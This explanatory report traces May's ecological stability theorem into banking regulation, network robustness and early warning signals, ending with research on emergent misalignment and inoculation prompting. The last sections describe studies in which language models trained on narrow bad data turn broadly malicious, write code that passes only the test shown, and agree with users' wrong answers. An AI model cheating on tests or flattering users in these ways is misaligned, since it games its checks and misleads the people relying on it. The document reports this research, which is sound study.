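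Each species therefore feels the influence of about *SC* others. Some influences are positive and some negative, so they partly cancel, and their combined strength is about σ√(*SC*) instead of σ*SC*. The community is stable if this is weaker than each species' own tendency to recover, which has strength 1:

σ√(*SC*) < 1

The full argument uses eigenvalues. Any disturbance is a mixture of patterns, and the real part of each eigenvalue is the rate at which one pattern grows or, if negative, fades. The eigenvalues of a large random matrix fill a disc in the complex plane, here centred at −1 with radius σ√(*SC*). The disc's right-hand edge is at σ√(*SC*) − 1, and if that is negative, every pattern fades.

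With σ = 0.3 and *C* = 0.1, a community of 100 species gives 0.95 and is stable, while one of 200 species gives 1.34 and is unstable. The limit is 111 species. In the 200-species community, the fastest-growing disturbance increases by about 40% in the time a species on its own would take to recover nearly two-thirds of the way. The change from stable to unstable is also very sharp in large communities, so a few extra species or links can cause it.

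### What the theorem ignores and what it assumes

May did not specify the shape of the distribution of interaction strengths, and he didn't need to. In *Random matrices*, Tao, Vu and Krishnapur (2008) proved that, as a matrix grows, the distribution of its eigenvalues comes to depend only on the mean and variance of the entries. They illustrate this with two 5,000-row matrices, one filled with random choices of +1 or −1 and the other with numbers drawn from a bell curve. The eigenvalues of both fill the same disc. The shape of the distribution is an irrelevant detail, and this is the same kind of universality that physicists found in magnets and fluids.

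The proof requires the random entries to be independent. It also describes only the overall distribution of the eigenvalues, which a single eigenvalue barely affects, whereas stability depends on the rightmost one. Allesina and Tang therefore add a further theorem, by which every eigenvalue lies inside the disc in the limit if the tails of the entries' distribution are not too heavy.

The assumption of independence fails for real species. When a fox benefits from eating rabbits, the rabbits suffer, so the two effects have opposite signs. Allesina and Tang (2011), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, worked out how such pairing changes May's limit. The table applies their criteria to the same example, with σ = 0.3 and *C* = 0.1.

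| How species interact | Criterion for stability | Largest stable community |
|---|---|---|
| at random | σ√(*SC*) < 1 | 111 species |
| as predator and prey | σ√(*SC*) < 2.75 | 841 species |
| as a mixture of mutual helpers and competitors | σ√(*SC*) < 0.61 | 41 species |
| all as mutual helpers | σ(*S* − 1)*C* < 1.25 | 42 species |

In the first three communities, interactions have the same average strength, and half are positive and half negative. The communities differ only in how the positive and negative effects are paired. When prey become more numerous, predators do too, and the extra predators reduce the prey again. Two competitors or two mutual helpers instead reinforce a disturbance. The review *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023) gives a general criterion, σ√(*SC*)(1 + ρ) < 1, where ρ is the correlation between the effects that two paired species have on each other. For predators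 and prey, ρ is about −0.64, which gives the limit of 2.75.

Further structure changes the limit again. In simulations with σ = 0.2 and *C* = 0.25, Allesina and Tang found that a random arrangement of predators and prey usually stayed stable up to 482 species, but one common model of realistic food webs did so only up to 202. Ecologists had generally expected realistic food webs to be more stable than random ones.

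A community that starts with random interactions may lose that randomness as species die out. Baron, Jewell and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Gaussian random matrices determine the stability of Lotka-Volterra communities*, simulated randomly interacting species until some went extinct. Extinction is selective, so the interactions among the survivors were no longer independent. The universality theorem still gave the correct location for most of the eigenvalues, but not for a single eigenvalue outside the main group, which can determine whether the community is stable. Predicting that eigenvalue required the full statistics of the surviving interactions.

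Field data give May's conclusion little support. *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems* (Jacquet, Moritz and colleagues, 2016) studied 116 food webs and found no link between stability and the number of species, their connectance or the variance of their interactions. *Will a large complex model ecosystem be viable?* (Rohr, Bersier and Arditi, 2025) also points out that an unstable community can leave its equilibrium, lose some species and carry on with the rest. Measured by long-term persistence, the paper's model ecosystems did better as they became more complex.

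May's theorem is correct, but it does not show that complexity makes real ecosystems fragile. An analogy based on that claim therefore has a weak prior association.

### From ecosystems to banks

May's criterion can easily be applied to a market if one assumes that the market is random in the same way. Sinha (2010), in *Are large complex economic systems unstable?*, imagined traders who are equally likely to buy or sell and who influence one another with random strengths. The equilibrium becomes unstable when σ²*NC* exceeds 1, where *N* is the number of traders. The formula matches May's because both come from the same matrix, so the match provides no evidence about real markets.

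Andrew Haldane, the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, made a broader case in a 2009 speech, *Rethinking the financial network*. He compared the 2008 failure of the investment bank Lehman Brothers with the SARS epidemic of 2002–2003, because in both cases fear did far more economic damage than the event that set it off. He and May published a fuller version, *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems*, in January 2011. It restates the ecological criterion and acknowledges two large differences between ecosystems and banking. Ecosystems are the survivors of a long evolution, whereas modern finance is young. Governments also rescue banks they consider too big to fail, so banking has often favoured "survival of the fattest".

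Their main model is a simplified description of bank balance sheets from May and Arinaminpathy (2009), in *Systemic risk*, rather than a model from ecology. Suppose every bank has assets of 100, including 20 in loans to other banks, has borrowed 20 from other banks, and has capital of 4 to absorb losses. If one bank loses 24 on its outside investments, its capital covers 4 and the banks that lent to it lose the remaining 20. With four lenders, each loses 5, which is more than its capital, so all four fail. With ten, each loses 2 and all survive.

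Haldane and May report that more links make it harder for a failure to spread in this model, the opposite of what one would expect from May's criterion. But if failures do reach the later rounds, more links mean that more banks fail. Haldane and May think falling prices are probably a more important danger than unpaid loans. When a failing bank sells its assets in a hurry, their price drops for every other bank that holds them, and the losses grow with each further failure. Banks may also hoard cash and stop lending to one another.

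The same feature can even be harmful in one source field and beneficial in the other. Large banks tend to have links with many small ones. In epidemiology, this pattern maximises the number of people a disease infects, but in ecology, similar patterns may allow more species to coexist and make a network more robust to random losses. Haldane and May mention both findings. To decide which applies, a regulator needs evidence from banks on whether trouble at one spreads like a disease.

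### What Haldane and May proposed

Haldane and May took their best-known proposal from epidemiology. A few people, the super-spreaders, cause a large share of infections, so vaccinating them protects everyone else. The proposal would likewise require the largest and most connected banks to hold much more capital than others. Regulators had tried to make every bank about equally unlikely to fail, but Haldane and May thought a bank should be less likely to fail if its failure would do more harm.

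Their second proposal, modularity, would divide the financial system into parts, as firebreaks divide a forest, so that trouble in one part does not spread to the rest. May had found some support for this in 1972. In the computations he used, random communities of 12 species with 15% connectance were almost never stable, but when the same number of links were confined to three separate groups of four species, 35% were stable. But Grilli, Rogers and Allesina (2016), in *Modularity and stability in ecological communities*, found that modularity has only a moderate stabilising effect for some parameter values, and that the opposite arrangement, in which most links run between groups, can be strongly destabilising.

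The third proposal is diversity. Suppose there are five banks and five kinds of asset, each with a 1% chance of losing enough value to ruin a bank that holds nothing else. If each bank holds a different asset, each has a 1% chance of failing, and all five fail together once in 10 billion cases. If every bank instead holds a fifth of each asset, its chance of failing is about 2.6 in a billion by Haldane and May's formula. Each bank is far safer, but because their holdings are identical, they all fail together, which makes the collapse of the whole system 26 times as likely. Algorithmic monoculture involves the same conflict between what is best for one firm and what is best for all of them. Diversity also has a drawback, because at least one of the five banks fails in about 5% of cases when each holds a different asset.

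Haldane and May also recommended capital requirements that rise in booms, and clearing derivatives through a central counterparty. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share price or a borrower's solvency. A central counterparty stands between the buyer and the seller of each contract, replacing many direct links with a hub. They warned that this hub must be extremely robust, or it would become a super-spreader itself.

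### Two replies

*Nature* printed two replies in the same issue. In one, *Proposing policy by analogy is risky*, the physicist Neil Johnson objected to basing policy on such models. He compared them to a paper plane, which helps explain flight but which nobody would scale up to the size of a 747 and board. People notice the paper plane's limits because they know aircraft, but even experts have poor intuitions about the financial system. In complex systems, a tiny change in the assumptions can turn a stable result into an unstable one. Financial links and institutions can also change in an instant, which standard models of food webs and epidemics do not allow for. Johnson wanted rigorous statistical tests against financial data before anyone proposed a policy.

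The economist Thomas Lux was more sympathetic. Economists had concentrated on how a single bank or investor makes decisions and had little to say about how a whole system fails, so he thought it essential to learn from fields that had studied networks. But he too wanted researchers to go beyond toy models, by measuring how derivatives and loans connect real banks and studying why banks choose their partners.

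The two replies conflict less than they seem to, because Lux mostly defends using the analogy to find neglected questions, while Johnson attacks using it to make predictions. Johnson is right about the models, since connectivity even affects stability in opposite directions in May's ecosystem and the simplified banks. But some of the proposals had support that didn't depend on either model.

### What regulators adopted, and why

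| Proposal | Where the idea had worked or seemed to | What regulators did |
|---|---|---|
| more capital for the most connected banks | vaccination of super-spreaders | an international surcharge, with a first list of 29 institutions in November 2011 |
| central clearing | engineered networks | a commitment by the G20 governments in September 2009 |
| modularity | forests, power grids and food webs | the Volcker rule in the United States and ring-fencing in Britain |
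| diversity | ecosystems | no comparable international rule |

Most of this was under way before January 2011. Haldane noted in April 2009 that the American and Swiss authorities had already announced plans for stricter rules for systemically important institutions. The Volcker rule, which bars banks from most speculative trading on their own account, became law in 2010. That year the British government also set up a commission under the economist John Vickers, which recommended separating high-street banking from riskier business. Haldane and May cite the Volcker rule and the British commission as examples of modularity in progress. Their article therefore cannot have prompted these reforms, though the earlier speech may have influenced some of them, since Haldane was a senior regulator.

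Regulators also gave financial reasons. Lehman Brothers' failure had shown how much harm one institution could do, and rescues had been costly for governments. Among large international banks, Haldane found no relation between a bank's size and the capital it held relative to the risk of its assets. By a simpler ratio that ignores risk, the biggest banks seemed to hold less capital than the others. Markets had also expected governments to support the larger banks before the crisis. These facts are a good argument for a surcharge even if banks don't resemble people with a disease.

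Regulators used data on bank losses to set the size of the surcharge. Under the method the US Federal Reserve published in 2015, if one bank's failure would do five times as much damage as another's, the first should be a fifth as likely to fail, so that the expected damage is equal. The Fed used records of past losses to estimate how much extra capital this would take. Haldane and May had argued for a similar principle, but regulators could not have calculated the surcharge from data on food webs or epidemics.

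In 2021 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, concluded that the reforms for banks considered too big to fail had made those banks more resilient. But many reforms took effect at about the same time, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the surcharge. The economists Favara, Ivanov and Rezende found that American banks subject to the surcharge lent less to companies, but those companies largely made up the difference by borrowing from other banks.

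The events of March 2023 showed two limits of the approach. First, capital protects a bank against losses better than against a run. Credit Suisse was on the list of systemically important banks and met its capital requirements, according to the Swiss authorities, yet customers withdrew so much money that the government arranged for UBS to take it over. Second, the list can omit a bank whose failure frightens other banks' customers. Silicon Valley Bank was not on it, but American regulators feared that its collapse would spread and protected all its depositors.

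### Building the theory from bank data

*Understanding Financial Contagion* (Caccioli, 2025) reviews what researchers have since found about how failures spread between banks. In models of lending between banks that use real data, one bank's default usually causes few others. Losses through shared investments are larger. A model of shared investments, based on the 2007 balance sheets of American commercial banks, had some success in identifying those that failed between 2008 and 2011. The two channels can also strengthen each other. In a study of Austrian banks, neither caused large cascades alone, but together they could if the banks' investments were similar enough.

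The effect of additional links depends on how many exist already. If banks have very few links, a failure stays local. If they have very many, each loan is small and losing one does little harm. Widespread failure is most likely in between. Near the upper end of this range, cascades are rare, but one that starts can bring down almost the whole system, so a long period without a crisis is weak evidence of safety.

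In *Pathways towards instability in financial networks* (2016), Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues derive a counterpart of May's criterion from bank accounting rules. They divide the amount each bank has lent to each other bank by the lender's capital. If the largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix is below 1, the system absorbs small shocks, but if it is above 1, the system may amplify them.

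In a large random network of banks, this eigenvalue approaches the banks' average ratio of interbank loans to capital. Unlike May's formula, this result has no square root, because the matrix entries are never negative. A species may suffer from one neighbour and benefit from another, so the effects partly cancel, but a borrower's loss never makes its lenders richer. Anyone applying May's criterion to a network of AI agents would first have to find out whether the agents' errors cancel or add up.

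Their version also explains how links can be harmful even when no bank's own accounts show more risk. Losses can grow only if they travel in circles, from one bank through others and back. Using the 2013 balance sheets of the 50 largest European banks, Bardoscia and colleagues started with networks that had no circles, then added links while keeping each bank's total lending and borrowing constant. Some networks became unstable when only about 3% of the possible links existed. Real loans between banks are confidential, so the team reconstructed them from these totals.

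The criterion can also test a regulation. International rules limit how much a bank may risk with any single partner, and the limit between the largest banks is 15% of capital. This limit prevents a single circle of loans from amplifying losses, but several circles together still can. If eight banks have each lent 15% of their capital to each of the other seven, the eigenvalue is 7 × 0.15, or 1.05, just above the threshold.

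The analogy with ecosystems helped most by suggesting that regulators should study the whole system. The criterion that finally applied to banks had to come from banking and differs from the one for ecosystems. Of the proposals, diversity has the most support from the evidence about shared investments, but regulators have done the least about it.

### The Internet's supposed weak point

Haldane also relied on a general claim about networks in which a few nodes, the hubs, have far more links than the rest. He argued that such networks, including the Internet, withstand random failures but are vulnerable to attacks on their hubs. The physicists Réka Albert, Hawoong Jeong and Albert-László Barabási had made this claim famous in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000).

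In scale-free networks, the number of nodes with *k* links follows a power law, *k*^(−γ), where γ is usually between 2 and 3. If γ is 2.5, nodes with 100 links are about 300 times rarer than nodes with 10, but a large network still has many of them. In a network with purely random links, a node with ten times the average number of links would almost never occur.

Albert, Jeong and Barabási removed nodes from simulated networks and from a map of the Internet. Removing 2.5% of the Internet's nodes at random hardly changed the average number of steps between the remaining nodes. When they removed the 2.5% with the most links, the average more than tripled. *Nature* put the result on its cover as the Achilles' heel of the Internet. The result suggested an obvious safety measure, protecting the most-linked nodes, or hubs.

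However, each node on that map stood for the whole network of an organisation, such as an Internet provider, rather than a single machine. Such a network may have thousands of routers in many cities, so an attacker can't remove it by destroying one building. To know what happens when equipment fails, one has to know how the routers themselves are connected.

*The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet* (2005), by the control theorist John Doyle and seven colleagues, showed that networks with the same distribution of links can have opposite weaknesses. For example, two networks can each have 36 users, four hubs with ten links each and one small router with four links. In the first network, the small router is in the centre and connects the four hubs, each of which serves nine users. In the second, one hub is in the centre and connects the other three, and the small router is at the edge,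 where it connects three users to the central hub. The table counts the pairs of users who can still reach each other.

| | Small router in the centre | Hub in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| everything works | 630 | 630 |
| the most important hub fails | 351 | 111 |
| the small router fails | 144 | 528 |

Both networks have four nodes with ten links each, one node with four links, and 36 nodes with one link, so counting each node's links can't distinguish them. But protecting only the ten-link hubs would leave the first network's weakest point exposed.

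Doyle and his colleagues argued that real routers resemble the first arrangement. A router can handle only a limited amount of traffic, so the more links it has, the slower each must be. It is also cheaper to combine the traffic from many slow customer lines near the edge of the network and carry it over a few fast lines. Routers with many links therefore tend to be at the edge, where a failure cuts off only local customers. The team found this pattern in Abilene, a network that linked American universities, whose core routers had only a few fast connections each. A network of the same size with its hubs in the centre would have carried much less traffic, because the hubs would have been bottlenecks.

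Some of the evidence for hubs in the core may also reflect errors in the measuring tool. Researchers often map routers with traceroute, a program that lists the machines a message passes through. It records only some of the links, and it can make a group of connected machines look like one router with a huge number of connections.

Doyle and his colleagues looked for the Internet's serious weaknesses mainly in its protocols, the rules its machines follow to exchange data. Networks traditionally accepted, without verification, one another's announcements about which addresses they could reach. In February 2008, a Pakistani telecommunications company trying to block YouTube within the country announced a false route to the site. Other networks accepted the route, and much of the world lost access to YouTube for about two hours. No hub had failed, and a map of nodes and links would not have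 shown this weakness.

A power law in the number of links per node lacks the theoretical support that the power laws at a critical point have. Doyle and his colleagues showed that the arrangement of links affects how a network responds to an attack.

### How common scale-free networks are

Scale-free networks, in which the number of connections per node follows a power law, seem to be far from universal, although researchers had reported them in many settings, from cells to social life. In *Scale-free networks are rare* (2019), Anna Broido and Aaron Clauset used statistical tests to compare a power law with other distributions in nearly 1,000 networks from biology, technology, society and other areas. Only 4% met their strictest criteria. For most, a log-normal distribution, which also has a long tail but a different shape, fitted at least as well.

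Some network scientists thought these tests too strict. Ivan Voitalov and his colleagues replied in *Scale-free networks well done* (2019) that real networks should not be expected to follow a pure power law, only to approach one among their most connected nodes. Under this broader definition, they found that scale-free networks were not rare. Matteo Serafino and his colleagues argued in 2021 that the limited size of real networks can hide an underlying power law, and found signs of one in many of the networks they examined. Petter Holme suggested that the two sides were partly talking about different things, since a power law may be a useful idealization for very large networks even when a finite network fails a strict test for it.

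Whether networks follow power laws matters for theories of how they grow, but much less for protecting them. Even if every network followed a perfect power law, the two small networks above would still need different safeguards.

Banks are a better case for protecting hubs than the Internet, which helped to inspire the idea. Caccioli reports that networks of lending between banks typically have a densely connected core, which usually contains the systemically important institutions, so their hubs are in the centre. In simulations, such long-tailed networks cope well when a random bank fails but badly when the most connected banks fail. Haldane's conclusion about hubs therefore has some support in banking, but that support comes from maps of how banks lend to each other and could not have come from the number of links alone.

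## Warning signs before sudden change: from lakes to model training

A map of a network can show where a failure would spread, but not how close the system is to failing. Ecologists have tried to judge how close it is from the system's fluctuations. Near certain tipping points, a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances, so its fluctuations grow and last longer. This effect is called critical slowing down. In principle, it can be detected without knowing how the system works, so researchers have looked for it in lakes, in people at risk of depression and in neural networks during training. Such a warning would be useful to AI developers because abilities and bad behaviour sometimes seem to appear abruptly.

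### Why recovery slows down

Let *x* be a system's distance from its stable state. If nothing disturbs the system, *x* shrinks according to d*x*/d*t* = −*kx*, where *k* is the recovery rate. In May's ecosystems, the rightmost eigenvalue gives this rate for the disturbance that takes longest to fade. Small random disturbances keep pushing the system away from its stable state. If their strength stays the same, then

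correlation between two measurements a time *t* apart = e^(−*kt*)

variance = constant / *k*

When *k* falls from 1.0 to 0.1, the correlation over one time unit rises from 0.37 to 0.90 and the variance grows tenfold. Similarly, correlations in physics extend over longer distances near a critical point.

The standard example is the saddle-node bifurcation, in which a slow change in conditions brings a stable and an unstable state together until both disappear. Its simplest equation is d*x*/d*t* = *r* − *x*², where *x* is now the state itself and *r* the outside conditions. The stable state is at √*r* and the unstable one at −√*r*, and a system that falls below the unstable state keeps falling. Near the stable state the recovery rate is 2√*r*, which reaches zero when the two states meet at *r* = 0.

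| Distance left to the tipping point (*r*) | Recovery rate | Correlation over one time unit | Variance, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 0.0625 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 2 |
| 0.0025 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 10 |

Three-quarters of the way to the tipping point, the variance has only doubled, so most of the signal comes late.

More generally, the theory covers bifurcations at which an eigenvalue reaches zero while conditions change slowly compared with the system's recovery. It doesn't cover jumps caused by a rare run of random disturbances or by an outside shock, such as a chemical spill into a lake. Either can push a system into another state while *k* stays constant. The system then recovers as quickly the day before the jump as it did years earlier, so its recovery rate gives no warning.

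### An experiment on a whole lake

Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, tested the theory by deliberately changing a lake's food web. Small plankton-eating fish dominated the lake, which had only 39 adult largemouth bass, a predator. The researchers added 12 bass in 2008 and 30 in 2009, and the bass produced about 1,300 young in 2009. The small fish gathered in shoals and became scarcer. Larger plankton-grazing animals took over, and the amount of algae began to fluctuate. By mid-August 2010 the lake resembled a neighbouring bass-dominated lake that the team had left alone for comparison.

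The team monitored fish, plankton and algae in both lakes every day over three summers, while floating sensors recorded chlorophyll, a measure of algae, every five minutes. The team calculated each day's warning statistics from the previous 28 days of data. In early July 2009, the recovery rate in the altered lake fell close to zero and the correlation from one day to the next approached 1. The variance was also high for most of that summer. These signals appeared more than a year before the change was complete.

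This is good evidence for the theory because the researchers caused the change and could compare the lake with a second one that had the same weather. But they changed only one lake, and its food web was already changing when the signals appeared. The experiment also did not test whether anyone could have reversed the change after the warning. Carpenter and colleagues describe their conditions as ideal and expect the signals to fail if a system crosses its threshold too fast or if measurements are poor. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*, Carpenter adds that the method requires intense and continuous monitoring, which may not be practical for every ecosystem.

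### Collapses that happen by chance

Few researchers can push a whole lake past a tipping point, so many test warning signals on historical records of systems that collapsed. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed that selecting systems this way produces false alarms. They simulated a population that stays near a stable size unless it happens to fall below a threshold, after which it dies out. Conditions never changed, so no tipping point was approaching, but 266 populations still collapsed by chance. Just before these collapses, variance and correlation rose more often than in a random sample of the simulations.

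A population that collapses by chance crosses the threshold after a quick run of bad luck. Several low measurements in a row raise the correlation, and the large excursion raises the variance. Yet most populations at that point would have recovered, so a warning would have been wrong even though these ones died out. The prosecutor's fallacy is a similar mistake. It treats the small chance that an innocent person would match the evidence as the chance that a person who matches is innocent. Collapses by chance are also rare, but someone who searches historical records for collapses will find them. In *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), Boettiger and Hastings repeat that such a record can look like the approach to a tipping point even when the shift was due to chance.

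They also fitted each record to an explicit model of a system approaching a saddle-node bifurcation. This method gave no false alarms for the 266 populations, because it tests for a more specific pattern than a rise in variance. They warn that it may still be vulnerable to the same bias. Repeated experiments avoid this bias because they include the systems that did not collapse.

### Predicting relapse in depression

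Sudden relapses into depression look somewhat like tipping points, and a warning could give doctors time to help. Much of the early hope for such warnings came from one middle-aged man with a history of depression, who rated his mood ten times a day for almost eight months while reducing his medication. Critical slowing down preceded his relapse, which came after about four months. *Anticipating the direction of symptom progression using critical slowing down* found that the signal in his data also indicated that his symptoms would get worse rather than better. But the same method correctly predicted the change in only a fifth to a quarter of 122 young adults at risk of mental illness, and it beat chance in only one version of the analysis.

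Smit, Helmich and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Slowing Down in Momentary Affect as Early Warning Signal*, followed 37 formerly depressed people who were coming off antidepressants. Each reported their mood five times a day for four months, for about 524 reports per person. Rising variance or correlation preceded only 32.9% of the relapses. On average, people who relapsed showed more than three times as many significant signals as those who stayed well, so the signals contain some information about risk, but they miss too many relapses to be of much use to a patient.

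False alarms are just as serious. *Detecting impending symptom transitions using early-warning signals* studied people in treatment for depression, some of whom had sudden changes in symptoms. In *Real-time monitoring of increases in restlessness to assess idiographic risk of recurrence*, Smit and Snippe (2023) tried a simpler alarm on 41 people coming off antidepressants. They used a control chart, a factory quality-control tool that flags when a running average leaves its normal range. The chart tracked each person's answers to the statement "I feel restless".

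| Signal | Found when symptoms changed or returned | Found when they did not |
|---|---|---|
| rising correlation in at least one mood measure | 89% | 62.5% |
| rising correlation, average over mood measures | 44% | 27% |
| rising variance | 11% | 12% |
| rising restlessness | 68.3% | 26.3% |

If half of the people in each study were going to change, the probability of a change would go up from 50% to only 59% after a rise in correlation in at least one mood measure, and to 72% after a rise in restlessness. The comparison is rough because the studies predict different events. But restlessness, the better warning sign, is a feeling connected with the illness, and monitoring it doesn't require a theory of tipping points.

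Helmich, Schreuder and colleagues (2024) review this research in *Slow down and be critical before using early warning signals in psychopathology* and find little support for using critical slowing down in clinical psychology. One difficulty is that many early studies compared groups of people over about a week, which can show that depressed people have more persistent moods but not that any one person's recovery slows before a relapse.

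The theory may also not apply. *Anticipating manic and depressive transitions in patients with bipolar disorder* suggests that some warnings were missing because the patients' moods were never stable, or because their episodes did not begin with the type of bifurcation that causes critical slowing down. The signal's cause is well understood in the field it came from, but nobody has established that relapses are tipping points of this type, which is the fact needed to justify using the signal for bipolar disorder.

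### Does grokking give a warning?

Researchers can repeat a small neural network's training many times, including runs in which nothing sudden happens. They have used this advantage mostly to study grokking, the delayed change from memorizing examples to solving new ones.

Theories conflict on what kind of transition grokking is. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) starts from a simplified network in which a penalty on large weights creates barriers that trap the network at low accuracy until the randomness of training carries it out. The logarithm of the waiting time is proportional to the batch size (the number of examples in each training step) divided by the learning rate. Doubling the batch size would therefore square the waiting time, for example from 100 time units to 10,000. If this account is right, grokking is a jump caused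 by noise, and slower recovery should give no warning of it.

*Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) treats grokking as a brief critical state and uses a measure of the geometry of the training gradients as its order parameter. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) instead measures how much of the variation in the network's internal activity lies in its five strongest directions, arguing that training loss and test accuracy are not natural order parameters. This work may eventually settle whether grokking belongs to the class the theory covers, but nobody can assume yet that it does.

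Lowering the learning rate can also produce what looks like critical slowing down. In a simple model of training near a minimum of the loss, each step removes a fraction of the remaining distance equal to the learning rate times the curvature of the loss. If the fraction is 0.1, the correlation from one step to the next is 0.90. Halving the learning rate raises the correlation to 0.95, although the loss surface has not changed. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, so their schedule could cause a false alarm.

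Most proposed alarms for grokking do not measure recovery. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) builds on earlier experiments in which a measure of curvature rose 10- to 1,000-fold, starting 600 to 1,600 steps before small networks learned to generalize. Critical slowing down would instead flatten the loss surface in at least one direction, because curvature pulls the weights back. In the earlier experiments, suppressing the weight movement associated with this curvature prevented grokking, but increasing the curvature did not make it happen sooner.

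Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, report false alarms as well as successes. They trained small transformers on modular addition and tracked the probabilities each network gave to the correct answers to 100 fixed examples. They fitted a linear model to how these probabilities changed over short windows of training. An alarm went off if the linear model's error exceeded ten times its usual level for that run in two consecutive windows.

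They tested the alarm on five runs that grokked and 12 that did not, from new random starting points. When a run that grokked was compared with one that did not, the first had the larger error about 93% of the time. The method worked much less well as an alarm. It caught four of the five runs that grokked, with a median lead of 1,068 steps, but it also went off in six of the other 12, so most alarms were false. Lowering the threshold to five times the usual level caught all five but set off 11 false alarms. With another set of starting points, the original rule caught none of the runs that grokked.

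Wang and colleagues also disturbed the networks directly. The same amount of noise pushed a network about three times as far off course when the model's error was high as when it was low. This test is closer to critical slowing down than the alarm is, because it measures the response to a disturbance instead of inferring it from fluctuations. Ecologists can rarely do this, but AI developers can copy a network partway through training and disturb the copy. Wang and colleagues do not claim that the result reveals the cause of grokking, or that their alarm works outside the settings they studied.

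The length of the measurement window can determine whether an alarm seems to work. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (October 2026) tested 63 combinations of measure, window and threshold on one type of network. Only one gave early warning in all 15 runs that grokked and no false alarms in five runs with random labels, which could never generalize. It tracked the size of the training gradient against a baseline from the first 5,000 steps, and gave a median warning of 2,500 steps. With a baseline of 2,500 steps, the same measure gave false alarms in all five runs with random labels. One success among 63 attempts could be luck, and the paper calls the result exploratory. *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in* (2026) likewise found that its detector went off in all three control runs with windows of 5 or 10 epochs, but in none with windows of 20 or 30.

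These alarms predict an improvement, but a safety alarm has to predict a change for the worse. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025) reports a closer example, from a small network trained on pictures of handwritten digits for up to 10 million steps. Long after learning to generalize, the network lost much of its accuracy on new pictures. Its accuracy on the training pictures stayed perfect and so gave no warning, but a measure of the correlations within each layer predicted the decline.

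### Emergent misalignment and the choice of measure

A model's score can jump even when the network is changing gradually. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model succeeds only if it gets all of them right. As its accuracy on each step rises steadily from 50% to 80% to 95%, its success rate rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. Someone who recorded only the success rate would think the ability had appeared suddenly. Charts of grokking often have a logarithmic time axis, which can make a change that takes up most of the training look abrupt. Researchers therefore need to check that a change is still sudden on a finer measure and a linear time axis before they look for warning signs.

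The same problem affects research on emergent misalignment, where a language model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. *Emergent misalignment evident in activations* tested models trained with different proportions of bad medical advice. The models' internal activity showed signs of misalignment when only 5% of the examples were bad, but the best behavioural tests detected it only at 50% or more. An apparent threshold at 50% may therefore result from how misalignment is tested.

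In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained models to behave badly and then well. They reproduced emergent misalignment and found that superficial features of the training data strongly affected it. Earlier work had suggested that a little good training quickly reverses the damage, but most of this rapid recovery disappeared once Rao and colleagues controlled for answer length. Sudden changes in the weights added by training, which earlier researchers had interpreted as phase transitions, did not consistently match changes in behaviour, so an alarm that detected them perfectly could still be a poor guide to what the model does.

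Critical slowing down may also not precede emergent misalignment in such experiments, because the researchers switch a finished model to bad data all at once, which is more like an outside shock than the gradual addition of bass to a lake. The theory might fit better if a model's training data got worse slowly, but someone would have to show that the model then approaches the right kind of bifurcation.

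A more direct kind of warning may be easier to find. *Emergent Misalignment* tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, at every saved stage of training on flawed medical and mathematical data. With the medical data, hallucinations increased early in training, before malicious behaviour emerged. This increase is a specific symptom, like restlessness before a relapse, so it can be useful even if no tipping point is involved. To use it as an alarm, developers would need to know how often hallucinations also increase in models that never become malicious.

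## Vaccination and inoculation prompting

Research on emergent misalignment has also produced inoculation prompting, a safeguard named after a medical one. Developers tell a model to misbehave while it trains on examples of misbehaviour. Once they remove the instruction, the model misbehaves less than if it had trained on the same examples without the instruction. The method works quite differently from a vaccine, and the case for using it comes from experiments on language models.

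A vaccine exposes the body to a harmless form or part of a germ. The few immune cells that recognise it multiply, and some of their descendants survive for years as memory cells. The body may take a week or two to produce antibodies against a first infection, but memory cells respond to a later one within days, often before the person falls ill.

### How inoculation prompting works

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, demonstrate the method with two harmless habits. They wanted to teach GPT-4.1 to write in capital letters, using only examples that were also in Spanish:

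1. They took school mathematics problems and rewrote the answers in Spanish and in capital letters.
2. They put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every example.
3. They trained the model on these examples in the usual way.
4. They removed the instruction and gave the model general requests in English.

A model trained without the instruction learned both to answer in Spanish and to use capitals. The inoculated model almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish but not to use capitals.

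Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising. Training pushes a model to make each word of an example more likely, and the push is proportional to one minus the word's current probability. If the instruction raises a Spanish word's probability from 1% to 95%, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.05. Training then does little to make speaking Spanish a general habit, but the model still has to learn to write in capital letters, because the instruction doesn't mention them.

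If this is right, an instruction should protect only if it elicits the unwanted trait. Tan and colleagues found that instructions describing the trait reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, while a similarly worded placebo did not. They also taught a small model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob" then inoculated the model against Spanish, though a matching instruction for a character who used capitals had a weaker effect.

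### Tests on less harmless habits

In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) independently proposed the same idea and tried it on four kinds of flawed training data.

| Model | Flawed training data | Effect of inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-7B | code written to pass only the test shown in the problem | more correct solutions and less cheating |
| Llama 3 8B | restaurant reviews that score high whenever they mention ambiance | the best instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy |
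| Gemma 2B | mathematics conversations in which the user is always right | less agreement with wrong answers, usually with a small loss of accuracy |
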